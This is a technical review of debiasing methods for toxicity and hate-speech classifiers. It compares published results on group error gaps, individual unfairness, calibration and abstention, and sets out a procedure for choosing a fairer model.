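Comparing two classifiers on the same comments is more precise than using independent samples, because the classifiers make many of the same mistakes. If one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the comments, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 for independent samples. Most differences between methods in race accuracy gaps are no larger than 1.0 point.

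Differences between training runs add to this. The tables seem to report a single run per entry, because every accuracy for race on Jigsaw equals a whole number of correct answers out of 800, and averages over several runs rarely would. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ran untreated BERT three times on the Civil Comments race data and found an average individual unfairness of 3.64, compared with 3.17 in the main table. That difference of 0.47 is more than twice the 0.22 by which attention entropy appeared to improve the score.

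Averaging the published results over all eight settings removes some of this noise:

| Training | Change in accuracy | Individual unfairness: race | Individual unfairness: gender | Individual unfairness: religion | Race gap, false positives | Race gap, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 2.78 | 0.56 | 1.49 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Group balance | 0.0 | 3.35 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
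| Group-class balance | −0.4 | 3.16 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| CDA | −0.7 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| Dropout | 0.0 | 2.97 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Attention entropy | +0.1 | 3.44 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Causal debiasing | 0.0 | 3.02 | 0.53 | 1.48 | 2.1 | 8.6 |

Individual unfairness was almost the same with causal debiasing, dropout and no debiasing. Attention-entropy regularisation looks slightly harmful for race, where individual unfairness rose in six of the eight settings. It had the smallest race gap in false negatives, but most of that improvement came from one Jigsaw setting, where the gap fell from 12.69 to 0.57 points. Neither method reduced accuracy on average.

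CDA's effects are too large and regular to be chance. Group-class balance did almost as well as CDA for religion but made the results for race slightly worse.

### The race results in numbers of comments

For race on Jigsaw, the published percentages are precise enough to work out the counts behind them. The test set has 800 comments, and the figures fit a set with 167 toxic and 633 harmless ones. The following counts for BERT reproduce each version's published accuracy and all three of its group gaps:

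| Training | Toxic comments missed (of 167) | Harmless comments flagged (of 633) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 18 |
| Group balance | 85 | 36 |
| Group-class balance | 118 | 7 |
| CDA | 87 | 31 |
| Dropout | 94 | 21 |
| Attention entropy | 94 | 26 |
| Causal debiasing | 90 | 26 |

Untreated BERT was 85.5% accurate overall but missed 59% of the toxic comments. With attention-entropy regularisation, it caught 4 more toxic comments but also flagged 8 more harmless ones. Changing the random seed could plausibly produce differences of that size.

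Each group has only 83 or 84 toxic comments, so the race gap in false negatives has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of 15 points. The seven versions of BERT have gaps between 0.7 and 13.7 points, so none of these gaps is clear evidence of unequal treatment.

With CDA, the number of harmless comments flagged rose from 10 to 22 for one race and from 8 to 9 for the other. This alone would be modest evidence, but the gap also widened in every other setting.

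Group-class balance mainly made BERT flag fewer comments. It flagged only 7 harmless comments but missed 20 more toxic ones than the untreated model did. A classifier like this can score low on individual unfairness partly because it predicts a probability of toxicity close to zero whichever group a comment mentions.

### How faithful the tested versions were

Wang and colleagues wrote their own versions of the debiasing methods. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every classifier on the same number of comments, so they left out the external sentences that Causal-Debias normally matches to the training data. In the original Causal-Debias ablation, debiasing was weakest without those sentences. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well the complete method works.

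Average individual unfairness for race was 3.02 with causal debiasing and 0.63 with CDA. One would expect similar reductions from the two methods, since Causal-Debias begins by swapping identity terms, as CDA does. The swapped comments must have had little influence on training in this version, perhaps because they entered only through a weak penalty.

The paper does not state the strength of either penalty. This matters a great deal for attention entropy, because the same value of $\alpha$ can have an effect tens of times stronger if the code omits the second softmax. A badly chosen strength could make the method look useless or harmful. However, Zayed and colleagues tried a range of strengths and also found no clear improvement.

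The fixed training size may also account for part of CDA's lower accuracy. Developers normally add the swapped comments to the originals, but here the swapped copies probably replaced some originals, leaving fewer distinct comments to learn from.

### Prompted language models

The same experiment includes three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which follow a written instruction to classify comments as toxic or not. They date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger. With a plain prompt on Civil Comments, Qwen3 4B was 69.55% accurate for race, 79.75% for gender and 77.50% for religion, between 8 and 9 points below untreated BERT. Its individual unfairness was lower than BERT's for race (2.55 against 3.17) but several times higher for gender (2.41 against 0.66).

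Wang and colleagues then told the models not to rely on stereotypes or biases. This instruction lowered individual unfairness and raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of three models, three kinds of bias and two datasets. They call it a good baseline for judging other ways of debiasing prompted models.

The counts for race on Jigsaw, worked out in the same way as BERT's, suggest a less flattering explanation:

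| Model | Toxic comments missed (of 167), plain prompt → fairness instruction | Harmless comments flagged (of 633), plain prompt → fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 → 139 | 340 → 45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55 → 117 | 211 → 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 → 37 | 400 → 281 |

With a plain prompt, the models flagged far too many comments as toxic. The instruction made them flag fewer, and accuracy rose because most of the comments are harmless. Llama's accuracy went from 54% to 77%, but it now missed 83% of the toxic comments. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have been 79% accurate. The fall in individual unfairness may have the same cause, since a model that rarely labels a comment toxic is less likely to change its label when the group changes.

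### Combining two kinds of debiasing

If CDA reduces the effect of swapped words but not the gaps on real comments, combining it with a method aimed at those gaps might help. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this for gender in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. They combined CDA, their causal method, with statistical methods that oversample, undersample or reweight the training comments to balance the data between men and women. They did not test EAR or Causal-Debias.

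Making a classifier insensitive to swaps of gendered words may not be enough to remove gender bias. The first test used a simple classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies by adding up a weight for each word. The weights of all gendered words were set to zero, so swapping those words could not change its predictions. For most occupations, the classifier still recognised men and women at different rates, because other words in the biographies also differ by gender.

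They then fine-tuned BERT on Jigsaw comments, with five runs per method. The table gives gender gaps in percentage points. The gaps on real comments compare comments about women with comments about men, while the swap gaps compare each comment with its gender-swapped version. A change of sign means the gap reversed direction.

| Training | Toxic comments caught: real gap | Toxic comments caught: swap gap | All comments flagged: real gap | All comments flagged: swap gap |
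|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.77 | 2.33 | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| CDA | −2.62 | 0.36 | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Oversampling | 2.21 | 5.24 | −1.21 | 1.33 |
| Reweighting | 2.09 | 4.92 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Undersampling with CDA | −1.66 | 0.14 | −1.90 | 0.11 |
| Reweighting with CDA | 0.56 | 1.08 | −1.76 | 0.33 |

CDA nearly eliminated the swap gaps but left the real gaps about the same. Oversampling gave the smallest real gap in the share of comments flagged, but more than doubled the swap gap for toxic comments. This may be because the real gap is negative and the swap gap positive in the ordinary model. Oversampling moved both in the positive direction, which brought the real gap closer to zero and pushed the swap gap further from it.

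The combinations reduced both kinds of gap. Undersampling with CDA had the smallest swap gaps, and reweighting with CDA had the smallest real gap for toxic comments, although that gap of 0.56 is uncertain because its standard deviation across runs is 1.27. Chen and colleagues chose how to combine the methods after finding that their first approach, which had worked for occupations, did badly on Jigsaw, so the reductions will probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

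Chen and colleagues note that even a perfect classifier would flag comments about women and men at different rates in these data, so the columns on toxic comments are more informative.

For occupations, the combinations of resampling and CDA reduced the real gap in correct recognition by 11% to 16% compared with resampling alone. Undersampling, with or without CDA, lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, probably because it discards training data. Chen and colleagues also tested an ALBERT model that had received CDA only in pretraining. After ordinary fine-tuning, it had larger gaps than a model that received CDA during fine-tuning. This supports the argument behind Causal-Debias for intervening during fine-tuning, but it doesn't support the method's particular loss.

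### Other tests of the two methods

In their experiment on general language tasks, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also ran seven other debiasing methods. All seven had weaker associations than EAR and untreated BERT, with mean absolute WEAT scores between 0.086 and 0.223. However, each result seems to come from one run, and none concerns hate speech.

*Bridging the Fairness Gap* (2025) uses Causal-Debias as a baseline, but only for accuracy on language tasks. The scores match those in the original Causal-Debias paper to the last digit, which suggests that the researchers copied them instead of rerunning the method.

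### An earlier negative result

Doubts about automatic debiasing predate both methods. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on tweets. In one approach, they trained the classifier alongside a much simpler model that received only the suspect words, so that the main classifier would gain less from relying on those words alone.

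The false positive rate on tweets with harmless mentions of identity was higher with the debiased versions (11.15% to 13.99%) than with ordinary training (10.24%), averaged over three runs. Some ways of filtering the training data lowered the rate, as did the subtraction method that Lu and colleagues later proposed.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues also found that the classifier trained on the original labels flagged tweets by Black authors more often than tweets by white authors, by 5.37 percentage points. Changing training labels that seemed to depend on dialect cut the gap to 3.67 points, a larger reduction than any of the automatic debiasing methods achieved. EAR and Causal-Debias both leave the original labels unchanged, so neither can correct a bias that the annotators introduced.

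## Choosing, combining and checking the trained models

No debiasing method has worked consistently enough for a developer to adopt it without testing it. It is safer to fine-tune several models, including one without debiasing, and compare them on comments like those the site handles. The others can use EAR, causal debiasing or CDA. The main alternative to these methods is to penalise the model during training for relying on words from a list.

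### Penalising the influence of listed words

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) estimates how much a word adds to a prediction, whatever the words around it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, turned this estimate into a training penalty. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", before the softmax. To measure a word $w$, SOC replaces its neighbours with alternatives from a language model and records how far $s$ falls when it masks $w$. The average over many sets of neighbours, $\phi(w)$, is the word's importance. The loss adds its square for every word in the text that is on the list $S$:

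$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{neighbours}}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

A simpler version, occlusion, masks the word only in the original text. Suppose masking "Muslims" lowers the score by 2.0 in "deport all Muslims" but leaves it unchanged with nine other sets of neighbouring words. Occlusion squares the single change, giving a penalty of 4.0. SOC averages the ten changes to 0.2 before squaring, so its penalty is 0.04. Under SOC, the model can therefore still use a group's name in combination with hostile words, but is penalised if the name raises the score whatever the surrounding words.

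Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, with a list of 25 terms, and on posts from Stormfront, with 10 of those terms. They measured false positives by running the models on New York Times articles that contained the terms, assuming that none was hate speech. The figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab model: news articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront model: news articles flagged |
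|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 10.6 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
| SOC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| SOC, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by 1.2 points. Removing the words did about as well on the news articles but lowered F1 by 4.5 points.

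Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, did not reproduce the Stormfront result. In their experiment, the stronger penalty raised the share of articles flagged from 8.1% to 9.1%. The original drop of 3.1 points was only about twice its standard error. On Gab, the weaker penalty lowered the share from 29.5% to 25.4%, a slightly smaller gain than in the original. With SOC, an epoch also took Kennedy and colleagues 19 minutes instead of 5.

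### Training attention to match human explanations

Instead of listing words to ignore, a developer can show the model which words to use. In the HateXplain dataset, annotators marked the words that justified each hateful or offensive label. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to attend to those words:

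$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the CLS token's attention that goes to token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if at least half the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to hateful and offensive posts.

The attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot exactly match the labels when several words are marked. The penalty is then smallest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked words. In a post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the marked words were "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". Training therefore pushes the head to place a fifth of its attention on "refugees", so this method can increase attention to identity terms.

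Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 100 increased the overlap between the model's attention and the human marks from 0.02 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subgroup AUC (0.717 to 0.716), BPSN AUC (0.717 to 0.719) and BNSP AUC (0.817 to 0.820) barely changed. On a Portuguese dataset, subgroup AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

Eilertsen and colleagues call the method's fairness competitive, partly because its BNSP AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.757 for an earlier BERT. But their own model scored 0.817 without the penalty, so most of that difference must come from something else in the set-up. The method makes the model's attention look more like human reasoning, but it does not clearly benefit the groups.

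### Penalising explanations, alone and in combination

Wang and colleagues tried penalties based on several kinds of explanation. They estimated each identity word's influence from attention, occlusion or gradients (how sharply the prediction responds to small changes in the word's vector), then added the average influence to the loss.

These penalties often improved fairness with little loss of accuracy, and the gap in false negatives fell most consistently. One gradient-based penalty cut BERT's race gap in false negatives on Civil Comments from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, the race gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to more than 3 points, even in the models chosen to minimise it. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different models, and a site can deploy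 only one of them.

Combining a penalty with a standard method lowered individual unfairness further. The table gives results for a penalty on the gradient multiplied by the word's vector, together with CDA:

| Individual unfairness | CDA alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.55 | 1.47 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.001 |

All 12 combinations that Wang and colleagues tested had lower individual unfairness than either of their parts, but this was the only measure they reported for these models. A model that gives every comment the same probability would score zero on it, and CDA alone lowered it while widening the race gaps in error rates. The combinations are promising, but a developer would still need to check their accuracy and group gaps.

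### What explanations can and cannot check

Wang and colleagues could not reliably use explanations to pick the fairest model. They ranked the candidates by the average influence of identity words on predictions for validation comments, and compared this with the ranking by individual unfairness on the test set. No type of explanation consistently worked as well as simply swapping identity terms in the validation comments. The researchers suggest that debiasing also changes the explanations, which makes them hard to compare between models.

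Explanations were better at finding individual biased predictions within one model. For BERT and race, the influence that occlusion assigned to identity words correlated with individual unfairness at 0.62. This could help with comments where swapping the identity words makes no sense, such as those that refer to a group's history.

Attention-based explanations were much worse at revealing bias in models trained with an attention penalty. Occlusion and most explanations based on gradient size still worked. A developer should therefore check the model with a different measure from the one used in training.

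Explanations that are easy to read are not necessarily the most useful. In a small study with 48 predictions, Wang and colleagues asked people to judge from an explanation how much the model had relied on racial bias. When people used the explanations they found easiest to interpret, their judgements had a correlation of only 0.12 with individual unfairness, compared with 0.43 for one version of occlusion.

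### A procedure for choosing a model

The following steps apply to any set of candidates, whichever methods produced them.

| Step | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the fairness measure and the largest acceptable accuracy loss | A selection rule that favours one method | A different rule gives a different winner |
| 2. Tune each method's strength on validation data for both | A penalty that is too weak or too strong | The model behaves like the ordinary one, or gives nearly every comment the same label |
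| 3. Train with several random seeds | A lucky run | Group gaps differ more between seeds than between methods |
| 4. Test on a second dataset | A gain that depends on one sample | The gain disappears or reverses |
| 5. Report each group's false positives and false negatives at the deployed threshold | Errors that averages and AUC hide | AUC improves, but the model flags more harmless comments about one group |

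*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compared four debiasing methods on predicting occupations from biographies, using seven selection rules. Each method won under at least one rule. Changing the allowed loss of accuracy from 5 points to 10 also changed which method won.

A formula that combines fairness and accuracy also contains a limit, though a less visible one. Wang and colleagues used the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus unfairness. At an accuracy of 78 and an unfairness of 3, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 1.5 points of fairness. A site may prefer a different ratio. If its data contain few toxic comments, the site should also limit the increase in missed abuse.

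**Tuning the strength.** In the Gab results, a site willing to lose 1 point of F1 would have to choose the weaker SOC penalty, where the model flags 16.8% of news articles, while a site willing to lose 2 points could choose the stronger penalty, where it flags 9.9%. The search over strengths should cover several orders of magnitude, especially for EAR, whose effective strength depends on the second softmax.

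Gaps between groups are too noisy to tune on when measured on a few hundred validation comments, so tuning needs thousands of comments per group. Individual unfairness was more stable in tests by Wang and colleagues, so it can help reduce the number of candidate models.

**Repeating the training.** In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen models on toxicity data, changing only the random seed. For one large model on HateXplain, balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless posts) stayed between 79% and 80%, but the gap in error rates between posts that mention religion and posts that don't ranged from 11 to 30 points. A developer who trained only once could have got one of the fairest or least fair models in the study.

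Suppose each method's group gap has a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds. The difference between two methods' average gaps then has a standard error of 3.8 points with five seeds per method and 2.7 with ten. These averages show which method is better. If the developer then deploys the model with the smallest gap, its gap needs to be measured again on a fresh test set, because the smallest of ten noisy measurements probably understates the model's true gap.

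A second dataset should use the same definition of toxicity as the first. Surana tested a model trained on news comments on HateXplain, and its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to guessing. But Surana counted HateXplain's "offensive" posts as negative examples, along with the normal ones. A good toxicity classifier would give many offensive posts high scores, so the difference in labels probably explains part of the drop. When the AUC is this low, gaps between groups are weak evidence of whether debiasing worked.

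Developers should not correct test labels after looking only at a model's mistakes, because this makes the model look better even if the labels that match its predictions are just as unreliable. Eilertsen and colleagues reviewed posts that their model seemed to have misclassified and removed 335 whose labels looked wrong. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

### Better ranking with more false positives

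Surana's May 2026 study shows why the final step needs error rates at a fixed threshold. It compared three ways of training DistilBERT. Ordinary training weights every comment equally. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss.

The next table compares ordinary training with reweighting. The error gap is the difference in error rate between comments that mention a group and comments that mention none, at a threshold of 0.5.

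| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC | Error gap (points) | Harmless comments with scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 → 0.884 | 19.9 → 21.7 | 0.5% → 10.4% |
| Black people | 0.764 → 0.822 | 16.7 → 22.8 | – |
| Muslims | 0.823 → 0.910 | 9.3 → 6.9 | 0.5% → 5.4% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.801 → 0.917 | 16.5 → 12.6 | 0.0% → 6.4% |

Reweighting improved BPSN AUC for all four groups, but the error gap grew for white and Black people. For all three groups with published figures, far more harmless comments scored above 0.9 after reweighting. For white people, the percentages are consistent with an increase from 1 to 19 out of about 183 harmless comments. A site that automatically deleted everything above 0.9 would have removed all 19, possibly including a remark condemning Nazis in Charlottesville that the reweighted model scored at 0.99.

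This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four toxic background comments score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and ten harmless comments about a group all score 0.65. BPSN AUC is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 flags none of the harmless comments. After retraining, nine of them score 0.1 and one scores 0.95. BPSN AUC rises to 0.9, but the site now deletes the harmless comment that scores 0.95.

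Tuning a separate threshold for each group did not close the error gaps. When Surana tried this on the ordinary model, the gap for white people fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for Muslims rose from 9.3 to 11.2. There were probably too few comments per group to tune the thresholds well.

Baldini and colleagues had more success with larger groups. They adjusted BERT's scores after training to even out errors between comments that mention any religion and those that mention none. The gap fell from 18 to 8 points overall and from 20 to 11 for comments about Muslims. Score adjustment needs no retraining, so it is an easy candidate to include, but the site must be able to tell automatically which comments mention religion.

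### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are toxic. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts comments into bins by score and averages the difference between the predicted and actual toxic share:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\,\text{toxic share in bin } b - \text{average score in bin } b\,\right|$$

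Surana's ordinary model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.013 overall, which is very good. Its ECE was higher for comments that mention a group than for background comments, by between 0.029 (women) and 0.134 (Jewish people). Surana calls this a hidden fairness violation because the same score means different things for different groups.

Part of that gap comes from small samples. A perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly over Surana's 15 bins would have an ECE of roughly 0.13 on the 83 comments about Jewish people and 0.07 on the 276 about white people. Real scores cluster near zero, so the effect is probably smaller, but the ordinary model's calibration gaps are still weaker evidence than they look.

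The effect of reweighting is clearer because it is measured on the same comments. Reweighting raised the calibration gap from 0.077 to 0.232 for white people and from 0.085 to 0.230 for Black people. Group DRO left no significant gaps, but only because calibration became poor everywhere, with an ECE of 0.118 even on background comments. This was also a weak test of group DRO, since background comments still received 83% of the group weight.

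Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides every log-odds score by a constant. Surana found that the best constant for all three models was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Dividing can make scores more or less extreme, but it cannot move them all in one direction, and group DRO had mostly shifted the scores of harmless comments upwards. Adding a constant to the log-odds might work better for the group DRO model.

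Good calibration for every group does not make error rates equal. For any classifier, the toxic share $\pi_g$, the precision and the two error rates satisfy

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{precision}_g}{\mathrm{precision}_g}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}_g)$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups, where 50% of cases in the first and 30% in the second are positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 makes both error rates nearly equal across the groups, but a score of 0.4 then counts as positive only in the second group. Calibration matters more when a site shows moderators a probability, while error rates matter more when it deletes comments automatically.

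### Leaving uncertain comments to moderators

Many sites let a classifier decide only the comments it is confident about and send the rest to people, which is called abstention. Coverage is the share of comments the classifier decides. Surana measured confidence as the score's distance from 0.5. The table gives results for the ordinary model, with gaps in percentage points relative to background comments.

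| Coverage | Overall error rate | Gap: white people | Gap: Muslims | Gap: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Sending 30% of comments to moderators cut the overall error rate by 86% and removed most of the gap for women and Muslims. For comments about white people, the error rate fell from about 25% to 12%, but it went from under 5 times the overall rate to about 16 times. Many of the remaining errors have extreme scores, so a filter based on confidence doesn't catch them.

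*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes how abstention can seem to work, because it usually improves average accuracy, while some groups fall further behind. Abstention works better when the model is already about equally accurate for all groups, which is a reason to reduce group gaps before adding it.

With group DRO, the error rate rose as the model left more comments to moderators. Surana attributes this to the model's poor calibration. The model still ranked comments well (AUC of 0.928), so the cause may be the upward shift in scores, which moves some harmless comments far above 0.5 and brings some toxic ones no closer to it. Measuring confidence from a better-placed threshold might restore the benefit, but Surana did not test this.

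A site that lets its classifier abstain should report, for each group, the error rates on comments the classifier decides itself and the share of comments it sends to moderators. If comments about Muslims go to moderators twice as often as others, they may wait longer to appear even when every final decision is correct.
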